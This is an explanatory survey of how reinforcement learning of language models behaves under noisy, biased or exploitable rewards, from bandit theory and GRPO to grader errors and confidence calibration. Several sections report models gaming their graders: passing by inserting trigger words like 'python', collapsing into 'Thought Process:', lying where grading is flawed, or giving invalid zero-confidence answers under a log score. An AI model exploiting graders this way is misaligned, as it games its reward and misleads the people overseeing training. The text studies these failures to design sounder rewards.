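These counts show when there is enough evidence to tell the answers apart. But a model in training changes after every batch, and each change affects which answers it samples next. Bad luck early in training can therefore lead the model to sample the true answer so rarely that it collects little evidence to correct the mistake.

Researchers study this as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with random rewards. They usually measure regret, the total expected reward lost by not always choosing the best option. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proved in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* that policy gradient converges to the best option with a small constant learning rate, of order g². They showed that the noise shrinks automatically as progress slows. In the two-answer case, this happens because both the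 signal and the variance contain the factor p(1 − p).

*Small steps no more* extended the convergence result to any constant learning rate, provided that no two options have equal average rewards. Even if the model sampled only lies, the probability of the truth after t updates would be at least c/t for some constant c > 0. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the model is certain to sample the truth again eventually.

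"Eventually" may be far beyond the end of training. For two options with rewards between −1 and 1, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, found that the growth of regret changes sharply when the learning rate η crosses a threshold near the reward gap g. When η is slightly below g, regret grows only as the logarithm of the number of updates T. When g is small and η is well above it, regret can grow roughly as T^(1 − g/η), which is T^0.8 when η is five times g.

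They also simulated 10,000 training runs with a gap of 0.1. The table shows how many runs had lost more than random guessing would have.

| Learning rate | After 5,000 updates | After 10,000 | After 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 7.6% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 19.9% | 17.6% | 15.5% |

On a scale from 0 to 1, this gap would be 0.05, so the 4/g² rule requires 1,600 samples of each answer. Comparing the averages of those samples would give the wrong answer about 0.2 per cent of the time. At the highest learning rate, policy gradient used over six times as many samples in total but did worse than guessing in 15.5 per cent of runs.

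A lower learning rate makes training more reliable but slower. Without noise, moving p from 1/2 to 0.99 takes about 54/(ηg) updates. Jia and Ouyang's learning-rate threshold for two answers, which accounts for noise in the payments, is g/s². At half that rate and with s = 1/2, the move takes about 27/g² updates, which is around 1,000 for a gap of 1/6 and 2.7 billion for a gap of 10⁻⁴.

The trainer usually doesn't know the gap. Baudry and colleagues show that a learning rate of √(log T / T), which doesn't depend on the gap, keeps regret below a multiple of √(T log T) for any two-option problem. This limits the lost payment, but it doesn't ensure that the model tells the truth. With a gap of 10⁻⁴, a model that lies a million times in a row has a regret of only 100, while √(T log T) is about 3,700.

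### More than two answers

Extra answers can make training much harder, even if they are obviously bad. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, considers a best answer, a second answer with a slightly lower reward, and many answers with far lower rewards. As the bad answers lose probability, the scores of the top two rise, but one rises faster by chance. By the time the bad answers have almost disappeared, one of the top two has nearly all the probability. If it is the second-best answer, training on the remaining two-answer problem starts from a very poor position.

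To avoid this, the learning rate may have to be of order g² instead of g. For a gap of 0.01, that means a rate of around 0.0001, ignoring constant factors. In *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) shows that a rate of about this size, reduced by a logarithmic factor, is enough in ordinary step-by-step training.

Jia and Ouyang prove logarithmic regret for many answers with a rate proportional to g divided by the number of answers. This is consistent with the failure in Lattimore's example because their bound also contains a constant that grows exponentially with the number of answers. With ten answers, a smallest gap of 0.01, a largest gap of 1 and a payment variance of 1, the constant is above 10²¹. The bound is therefore of little use until a run is far longer than any practical one, and Lattimore's example has enough answers for the failure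 to occur before then.

Counting satisfying assignments under the Brier payment is similar, since only large miscounts reduce the payment much. A model could quickly learn to give roughly the right number and then settle by chance on a number next to the correct one.

### Larger payments

Multiplying every payment by 1,000 increases the gap and the noise by the same factor, so s²/g² and the number of samples needed to learn the truth stay the same. The larger payments can still persuade a rational prover to do demanding work.

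The updates become 1,000 times larger, as if the trainer had raised the learning rate. Jia and Ouyang's threshold g/s² falls by the same factor, so the trainer has to lower the learning rate to stay below it. *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (2026) proves a lower bound for a wider class of problems. It constructs two problems that look nearly identical but reward different actions, and shows that the number of samples needed to tell them apart grows as the square of the ratio of the largest reward to the permitted error. Multiplying all rewards by the same factor leaves this ratio unchanged, so the lower bound doesn't change either.

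Many training programs remove the scale of the payments. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, the model answers the same question several times. The program subtracts the average payment for these answers from each payment and divides the result by their standard deviation. Payments of 0, 1, 1 and 0 become −1, 1, 1 and −1, and so do payments of 0, 1,000, 1,000 and 0.

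This normalisation can greatly enlarge a tiny gap if the payments have no noise. If two true answers each receive exactly 0.7501 and two lies each receive exactly 0.75, the program also turns these payments into 1 and −1. But if the noise is much larger than the gap, the truth's average lead after normalisation is only about g/s. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds how far the trained model falls short of the best one, and this bound depends crucially on the mean squared error of the estimated gradient. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales that error along with the signal.

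### A penalty for leaving the starting model

The size of the payments does matter if the trainer also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. The usual penalty is a constant b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new probabilities differ from the old ones. If the model starts with probability p₀ of telling the truth, training maximises

pg − b[p log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))].

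The derivative is zero when the gap equals b times the increase in the log-odds. So at the optimum,

new odds of truth = old odds of truth × exp(g/b).

*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) uses the general version, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/b) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The table shows the two-answer optimum for b = 0.01.

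| Gap | Odds of truth multiplied by | Truth, starting from 50% | Truth, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 17 million | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |
| 1/60 | 5.3 | 84% | 37% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.01 | 50.2% | 10.1% |
| 4⁻²⁰ | 1.0000000001 | 50% | 10% |

These results assume perfect training with unlimited samples. With a gap of 10⁻⁴, the model should hardly change, because the penalty for moving would outweigh the extra reward.

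Larger payments can move the optimum from 50 to 99 per cent, which requires g/b to be about 4.6. With b = 0.01, that means multiplying the payments by about 460 if the gap is 10⁻⁴, and by about 50 billion if it is 4⁻²⁰. Dividing b by the same number would have the same effect. Neither change reduces the number of samples needed to find out which answer pays more.

If the program normalises the payments before applying the penalty, a larger budget again makes no difference. With large groups and a gap much smaller than the noise, the odds grow by a factor of about exp(g/(sb)). For a gap of 10⁻⁴ and s = 1/2, this factor is only 1.02.

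### Getting more evidence from each answer

The verifier can repeat its random test k times on each answer and use the average as the reward. This divides the variance by k, so training needs only 1/k as many answers. With a gap of 1/6 and 25 tests per answer, the number of samples of each answer falls from 144 to about 6. The total number of tests stays the same, so this mainly helps when generating an answer takes much more compute than testing it.

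Extra tests can't help with answers the model never gives. If it gives the true answer 1 per cent of the time, most small batches contain no true answer, so the signal is as large as the noise only after about 97 answers, even if every payment is exact.

Testing rival answers on the same random draw can save much more. Suppose a share v of a formula's assignments satisfy it, and a rival answer states v + d. Let x be 1 if the tested assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. With the payment 1 − (x − stated share)², the truth earns more than the rival by

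(x − v − d)² − (x − v)² = d² − 2d(x − v).

The average difference is d², as before. Its standard deviation is 2d√(v(1 − v)), which shrinks with d because most of the randomness affects both payments equally and cancels. The signal therefore matches the noise after 4v(1 − v)/d² shared tests.

With separate tests, the noise in each payment stays about the same however close the two statements are, so the number of pairs of tests needed is of order 1/d⁴. The exception is when v is close to 1/2, because the Brier payment for a nearly correct count then barely depends on the test.

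| Method, for a true share of 1/4 and a stated share of 0.26 | Pairs of payments until signal matches noise |
|---|---|
| Separate tests | about 9 million |
| The same test for both answers | 7,500 |
| The same test, with payments converted to 0 or 1 by a shared random number | about 755,000 |

Converting the payments to 0 or 1 loses much of the benefit, even though the verifier uses the same random number for both answers. The two payments are usually equal, but when they differ, they differ by the whole budget.

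*Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient* (2026) finds a more modest benefit in a general model of policy gradient. A learner that gets feedback on one policy at a time needs at least on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples to reach an accuracy of ε. Linked feedback on two policies lowers this bound to the order of 1/ε³. Known methods match both bounds.

Shared tests don't help with the direct bet on the majority. Whenever "yes" receives 1, "no" receives 0, so a verifier that has rewarded one answer already knows what the other would have earned. Shared tests also don't make the exact count practical to learn. With 20 variables and a quarter of the assignments satisfying the formula, telling neighbouring counts apart takes about 800 billion shared tests, while the verifier could find the exact count by checking all of the roughly one million assignments.

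### Learning across many questions

A language model uses the same parameters for many questions, so evidence from one can change its answers to others. If a gap of 10⁻⁴ requires 400 million samples of each answer, a training set of a million similar questions needs only about 400 samples of each answer per question, though the total is the same.

The relevant gap is also the average over questions if one shared parameter controls how often the model tells the truth and the model starts with the same p on every question. The expected gradient is then p(1 − p) times this average. If 99 per cent of questions have a gap of 0.1 and the rest have a gap of 4⁻²⁰, the average is 0.099, and about 400 samples of each answer are enough in total. Because the reward gap is a worst case, it can greatly overstate how hard this model is to train.

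This benefit depends on the model treating easy and hard questions alike. If the easy questions only reward a rough count, the model may learn to estimate and still get the last digits wrong. Exact counting would also earn the highest payment on the easy questions, but training may barely favor it over a good estimate.

### Errors that do not average out

More samples reduce noise, but they don't remove consistent errors in the payment rule. If these errors favour the lie by e on average, the expected gradient is p(1 − p)(g − e). If e exceeds g, training moves the model towards lying, and more samples make it do so more reliably.

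Rounding alone can cause this. Suppose 37 of 100 bits are ones and the verifier pays a Brier score, rounded to the nearest cent, from a budget of one dollar.

| Stated count | Exact expected payment | Expected payment after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 37 (true) | $0.7669 | $0.7638 |
| 38 | $0.7668 | $0.7712 |

A prover who states 38 loses a hundredth of a cent before rounding but gains about three quarters of a cent after it. The verifier can fix this by rounding at random. For example, if the exact payment is 60.31 cents, it can pay 61 cents with probability 0.31 and 60 cents otherwise. This adds a little noise but keeps the average payment correct.

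A model can learn to lie from a biased reward faster than it learns to tell the truth from a correct one. With a gap of 10⁻⁴, the model needs about 400 million samples of each answer to learn that the truth earns a higher reward. If an error gives the lie an advantage of 0.001, the lie earns 0.0009 more than the truth, and the model needs only about 5 million samples to learn that. An error smaller than the gap can still slow training. An advantage of 0.1 for the lie reduces a gap of 1/6 to 1/15, which raises the number of samples from 144 to 900.

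Errors that affect both answers equally do less harm. If the grader (the program or person whose judgement sets the reward) randomly reverses 10 per cent of 0-or-1 rewards, the gap shrinks by a fifth. The true answer still earns more on average, but training needs about 1.6 times as many samples.

With many questions, the effect of a bias depends on whether the model can tell which questions it affects. Suppose true answers get 0.05 more reward on 90 per cent of questions, but grading errors give false answers 0.2 more on the rest. True answers still get 0.025 more on average, so a model that must behave the same way everywhere learns to be honest. But a model that can recognise the badly graded questions gets more reward by lying on those and telling the truth on the others.

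## Language models rewarded by graders that make mistakes

In the simplest case, the probability of a grading error depends only on whether the answer is right. Suppose a grader passes right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, and a pass earns a reward of 1. A right answer then earns t on average and a wrong one earns f, so the reward gap is t − f, which statisticians call Youden's index.

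Such errors are common in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program or another model checks each answer against a key or a set of tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of these checks. The error rates it collects imply quite different reward gaps, though the studies used different sets of answers.

| Grader of mathematics answers | t | f | t − f |
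|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 0.896 | 0 | 0.896 |
| Reward model (AceMath-7B-RM) | 0.608 | 0.020 | 0.588 |
| Language model acting as grader | 0.838 | 0.336 | 0.502 |

An accurate grader can still have a reward gap of zero. If only 5 per cent of a model's answers are right, a grader that fails every answer is 95 per cent accurate, but it gives right and wrong answers the same reward.

### The sign of the gap

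Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40 times in 100, and the grader passes right answers with probability t = 0.55 and wrong ones with probability f = 0.50. On average, it passes 22 right answers and 30 wrong ones. Most of the rewarded answers are wrong, but training still favours the right ones because policy gradient compares each reward with the average reward, 0.52. Right answers earn 0.03 more than this on average, and wrong answers earn 0.02 less. With a gap of only g = 0.05, learning is slow and needs about 1,600 samples of each answer by the 4/g² rule.

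Now let t = 0.50 and f = 0.60. The grader passes 20 right answers and 36 wrong ones, and the average reward is 0.56. Wrong answers now earn more than the average, so the model gradually stops giving right ones.

The average reward rises in both cases, so a trainer who sees only the rewards can't tell whether the model is learning or unlearning. With the first grader, the reward rises from 0.52 towards 0.55 as the model learns, and with the second, from 0.56 towards 0.60 as it unlearns.

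### Experiments with random errors

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the sign directly. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs, and randomly changed the verdicts of the unit tests that set its reward. They did five runs of 1,410 updates for each setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of the 594 test problems on the first attempt.

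| t | f | Gap | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The model improved under every positive gap and hardly changed when the gap was zero. A gap of −0.1 was enough to make it lose almost all of its ability.

Of the two graders with a gap of 0.3, the strict one did better. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so in Rad and colleagues' equations the push towards right answers is the gap divided by that deviation. At the start of training, the strict grader passes few answers, so its rewards vary little and the push is larger. By the same equations, the lenient grader gives the larger push late in training, but these runs stopped long before that stage.

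The equations also predict that any positive gap eventually leads to the same accuracy, so noise affects only the speed of learning. The experiment can't confirm this, since the noisy runs were still behind when they ended. The prediction fails if the trainer penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. The odds of a right answer are then multiplied by exp((t − f)/b), according to the formula in the previous section. With b = 0.1 and a starting accuracy of 12.8 per cent, the best achievable accuracy is over 99.9 per cent for a perfect grader, about 75 per cent for a gap of 0.3 and about 5 per cent for a gap of −0.1.

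In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 simple Python problems. For each problem, their program had a fixed probability of reversing every test result for all 16 answers. A reversal rate of 20 per cent gives t = 0.8, f = 0.2 and a gap of 0.6. Before training, the model scored 0.487, where the score is roughly the share of unit tests passed.

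| Reversal rate | Gap | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.900 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.896 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.880 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.817 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.599 |

The model improved even at 50 per cent noise, where the reward gap between right and wrong programs was zero. It improved because the noise didn't affect the penalty of 0.25 for answers without a code block. Many early answers ran out of space before they reached any code, so the model could gain a good deal just by finishing them.

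Lv, Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025). They trained Qwen-2.5-7B and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, where it started at about 5 per cent. Accuracy peaked at 75.85 per cent with correct rewards and at 72.02 per cent when they reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of questions. At 50 per cent, training collapsed. Gupta and Joshi read this as a failure to learn, which is what a gap of zero predicts. They also point out that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30 per cent of rewards were reversed. Its gap was still 0.4, so the sign of the gap alone doesn't determine whether training succeeds.

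Plesner and colleagues found that independent errors on individual answers did more harm than reversing the grades of every answer to a question. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the best score was 0.864 with individual errors (from only two runs) and 0.891 with whole-group reversals. When errors apply to a whole group, they preserve or reverse every comparison between its answers, while individual errors scramble the order. Lv and colleagues had reversed whole groups because they expected individual errors to do little harm.

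### Correcting for known error rates

If the trainer knows t and f, there is a simple correction. Replace the grader's verdict r, which is 0 or 1, with

(r − f)/(t − f).

The corrected reward averages exactly 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. If the grader passes 55% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones (t = 0.55, f = 0.50), a pass becomes 10 and a fail becomes −10. The gap between the average rewards for right and wrong answers rises from 0.05 to 1, but the model needs as many samples as before, as it would with any scaled-up reward. GRPO's normalisation would cancel the change, so researchers apply such corrections after that step.

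Corrections can help more when the grader's errors depend on the kind of answer. Gupta and Joshi describe a method by Cai and colleagues that sends about a tenth of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small model to estimate how often the checker rejects correct answers. When the errors depended on the answer's format, the method raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real graders, it added 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) uses estimated error rates in a similar way and raised mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points, but it needs a positive reward gap.

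Both methods assume that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. A mistake in the answer key breaks this assumption because the right answer always fails and one wrong answer always passes, making the reward gap between them −1. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that models trained on truly wrong keys did 8 to 10 per cent worse in mathematics than models trained on correct ones. Earlier studies had reported almost no loss, but their supposedly wrong keys included many right answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues' correction failed on keys with mistakes even when it used the true error rates.

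Another option is to widen the gap itself by asking the grader repeatedly and taking a majority vote. If the grader's errors were independent, a vote over 101 verdicts would raise t from 0.55 to about 0.84 and leave f at 0.50. But real graders tend to repeat their own mistakes and to make the same mistakes as each other. In one test that Gupta and Joshi report, nine leading language models together were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

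### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Some graders give a score on a continuous scale instead of a pass or fail. Researchers usually call such a grader, or reward model, accurate if it ranks better answers above worse ones, however small the margin. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), by Razin and co-authors, proves that an accurate reward model can still be poor for training. If its scores vary little over the answers the language model currently gives, changing the probabilities of those answers hardly changes the average reward, so the gradient is small. Both the reward and the true quality of the answers then rise slowly.

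In the two-answer case without noise, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p)g², which is small when the gap g is small or when the model nearly always gives the same answer.

One reward model might rank every pair of answers correctly but score them 0.51 and 0.50. Another might rank the answers to a tenth of the questions the wrong way round but score each pair 0.75 and 0.25. The second model's gap is 50 times as large, so a policy trained on its scores with plain policy gradient learns the right answers to the other nine tenths about 50 times faster. It also learns the wrong answers to the remaining tenth faster. GRPO's normalisation would remove most of this difference in speed if the scores had no noise.

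The best reward model also depends on the model being trained. A test that passes only perfect programs is useless for training a model that never writes one, because every answer gets a reward of 0. A less accurate grader that gives partial credit would reward bad answers more than very bad ones.

Training results fit the general point that accuracy is a weak guide. They don't test the theorem, because the experiments didn't isolate the variance. Lv and colleagues found that a reward model with 85 per cent accuracy led to only slightly better answers than one with 75 per cent, while one with 65 per cent led to clearly worse answers. Gupta and Joshi mention a checker called xVerify that was far more accurate than a common alternative but improved the trained model by just 0.8 points.

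### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

A model can learn to trigger a grader's errors if they depend on an answer's wording, but not if they are random, meaning equally likely on any wrong answer. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error by training small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The table shows the percentage of sums that each model got right.

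| Grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Fails half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Passes answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

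The grader in the last row passes every right answer and, at first, few wrong ones, so t − f begins close to 1. But t − f is an average over the wrong answers the model gives, while the reward gap of a rational proof compares the right answer with the wrong answer that gets the highest reward. Here a wrong answer that contains "python" gets the same reward as a right one, so the reward gap is zero from the start.

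When the reward gap is zero, the reward doesn't determine where training ends up. A model that starts its answers with "Certainly" can still do the arithmetic properly, and it stops improving only because nearly every answer now passes. The models that started their answers with "python" began to write code and make up its output, so they lost the arithmetic ability they had.

Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo3-7B with 51 three-word triggers. The outcome depended mainly on how common the trigger was at the start and on whether answers containing it were correct more often than average. When the trigger was "reason step by", the model learned to repeat its instructions and almost never solved a sum. The rarer trigger "let me verify" did no harm, because the model learned to answer correctly without it.

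They also weakened the "python" error, either by having the grader reward the word only some of the time or by using a perfect grader for some of the training steps. A rough calculation, which isn't in the paper, gives the reward gap between a right answer and a wrong one containing the word. The results follow this gap fairly closely.

| How often "python" rescues a wrong answer | Gap | Result |
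|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | collapse |
| In 9 steps out of 10 | 0.1 | slightly slower collapse |
| 80% of the time | 0.2 | long delay, no full collapse |
| In every other step | 0.5 | no collapse |
| 50% of the time | 0.5 | nearly normal training |

The average t − f can also understate how much a model can learn from a grader. One grader failed every answer in English, so at first it passed almost nothing and t − f was close to zero. But it still gave right answers in other languages a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and after a delay its accuracy rose.

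These errors were all artificial, but models also find errors in real graders. Gupta and Joshi report a training run in which the grader, a language model, accepted the words "Thought Process:" as an answer, and 94 per cent of the answers turned into those words. In another study, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

### Scores that rise under useless rewards

If the reward gap is zero, training should teach a model nothing about which answers are right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported an apparent exception in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness, and its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose.

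| Reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that match a wrong key | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Answers in the right format | 13.8 |

Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from such rewards or got worse. The effect therefore seems to depend on what a model learned before this training.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change the probability of each word, often to about 20 per cent either way. A word with probability 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit, so clipping restrains only its decreases. A word with probability 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024, so clipping restrains its increases too. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, so likely words gain on balance. This model was already likely to reason in code.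 Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of answers using code rose from about 65 per cent to over 90 per cent under such rewards, and those answers are more often right.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes part of this. It finds that the clipping bias is too small to provide a learning signal, and attributes the main effect of clipped training on random rewards to a change in entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers. Such a change alone could raise a score a great deal. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, the untrained Qwen3-1.7B got 20.6 per cent of sums right at the normal sampling setting and 53.3 per cent at a setting that favours likely words.

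Memorisation may also contribute. According to Gupta and Joshi, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, correctly completed 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. On fresh problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers inside the model through which this kind of training brings out memorised answers.

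Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise the more basic objection that some of the reported gains may come from measuring the untrained model badly. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples, since adding examples requires no training.

These explanations are partly compatible. If a model has seen the problems before, its most likely answers are often right, so anything that makes it favour them will raise its score. Gupta and Joshi treat the question as open.

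### What a rising score reveals

A rising training reward is weak evidence about the gap, because policy gradient raises the reward whether the gap is positive or negative. A rising benchmark score is better evidence, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points with a gap of zero. A trainer can rule out some other explanations for a gain by doing a second run with random rewards and testing on problems written after the model's training data was collected. If the real grader still produces a larger gain than random rewards in several model families, it probably separates right answers from wrong ones on average, though some rare wrong answer may still earn full marks.

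Measuring t and f on the model's own answers is more direct. With 200 right and 200 wrong answers checked by hand, the standard error of t − f is at most 0.05. But if a trick appears in one wrong answer out of a thousand, a sample of that size will probably not include it.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the data from ordinary training are in general not enough to detect the errors a grader accepts, or to guarantee fewer of them without also losing right answers. They propose auditing some answers for correctness and adding a correction based on the results. At any given point in training, the correction makes right answers more likely and accepted errors less likely, as long as it is stronger than the grader's pull towards the errors.

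One round of checks at the start isn't enough, because f can change as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader without an answer key that passed 32 per cent of the wrong answers from weak models and 83 per cent of those from strong ones.

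## Language models paid by the Brier score

When a model is trained with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and the model tends to become overconfident. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. Afterwards the model nearly always stated a confidence above 90 per cent, but only 63 per cent of its answers were right.

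They also tried a reward that depends on the model's stated confidence. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, its estimate of the chance that the answer is right. It receives 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. This is the usual reward for correctness minus the squared error of the Brier score.

### What honest confidence earns

If the answer is right with probability p, the correctness reward averages p and the squared error, as in the counting protocol, averages p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The expected reward is therefore

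p − p(1 − p) − (p − q)² = p² − (p − q)².

The model does best by stating q = p, which earns p². A confidence off by 0.05 reduces the reward by 0.0025, and one off by 0.3 reduces it by 0.09.

Since p² rises with p, the likelier answer still has the higher expected reward, but the gap is p₁² − p₂² instead of p₁ − p₂. For answers with chances of 0.2 and 0.1 of being correct, the gap is 0.03, compared with 0.10 under the plain correctness reward. For chances of 0.9 and 0.8, it is 0.17, again compared with 0.10. The squared error therefore weakens the incentive on hard questions and strengthens it on easy ones. The reward also ranges from −1 to 1, a width of 2, so the gap of 0.03 is 0.015 per unit of budget.

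The smaller reward gap hurts training less than it might seem to, because the rewards also become less noisy. At a stated confidence of q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one, so rewards vary little when confidence is low. If the model states its confidence honestly for both answers in the first example, telling them apart takes only about 30 per cent more samples than under the plain reward.

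### When a surely wrong answer pays best

The correctness reward is essential because, with the squared error alone, an answer that is certain to be wrong earns the highest possible payment when given with zero confidence, like the table that fails every condition in the two-prover protocol. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the squared error alone, it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy.

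Adding a correctness reward of 1 to a logarithmic score doesn't solve the problem. The model then receives 1 + ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The table compares this rule with the squared error at normal and double weight.

| Chance of being right | Correctness and squared error | Correctness and doubled squared error | Correctness and logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
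| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Under the logarithmic score, a model does better by writing nonsense and stating zero confidence whenever its chance of being right is below about 0.648, according to Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. With the doubled squared error, the threshold is 0.5.

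Damani and colleagues prove that the likelier answer always earns at least as much as a less likely one if, at every confidence p, the penalty for a right answer exceeds the penalty for a wrong one by no more than the correctness reward. For the squared error the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, so a correctness reward of 1 is just enough. For the logarithmic score the difference is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so a larger correctness reward confines the problem to answers with smaller chances of being right but never removes it.

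Models sometimes learn to exploit this loophole. In a toy task by Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B saw up to five draws from five options with unknown odds and had to predict the next one. The prompt also allowed an invalid answer with zero confidence. Under the logarithmic score, the model learned to give the invalid answer almost every time, while under the squared error it made real predictions and got 34.4 per cent right. The logarithmic score did not have this effect on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5 per cent, compared with 62.1 per cent under the squared error.

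Tan and colleagues found a partial collapse in Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA that lacks some of the necessary paragraphs.

| Reward | Easy questions right | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

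The doubled squared error cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by over half on hard ones, as the theory would suggest. It reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but did little harm on another, so a bad incentive doesn't guarantee a collapse within one training run.

Limiting the stated confidence to a range such as 1/203 to 202/203 makes the logarithmic score safe if its weight is small enough. Another solution is to fix the answer before training the confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) did this with a logarithmic score. Training changed only the confidence, so the model couldn't get a higher reward by answering badly, and accuracy stayed about the same.

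### Accuracy and calibration after training

The usual measure of honesty about confidence is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers by stated confidence into bins, often ten, and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

Damani and colleagues trained one model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and another on 15,000 mathematics problems from the Big-Math collection, sampling 32 responses to each question. The last column of the table is the square of the calibration error. Because an average of squares is never less than the square of the average, this is the smallest average loss of reward that the measured miscalibration could cause under the combined reward.

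| Training and test questions | Reward in training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Payment lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| | correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| | with squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| HotpotQA, tested on six other sets | before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| | correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
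| | with squared error | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Big-Math, tested on three mathematics sets | before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| | correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| | with squared error | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Big-Math, tested on five other sets | before training | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| | correctness only | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| | with squared error | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The combined reward greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. Part of the benefit came from having the model write about its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Without that step, the calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09 instead of 0.03.

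Results with other models varied. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had a calibration error of 0.09 under the combined reward and 0.38 under the correctness reward. Qwen3-8B, a newer model, had errors of 0.23 and 0.36, so even under the combined reward it was still losing at least 0.05 per answer on average.

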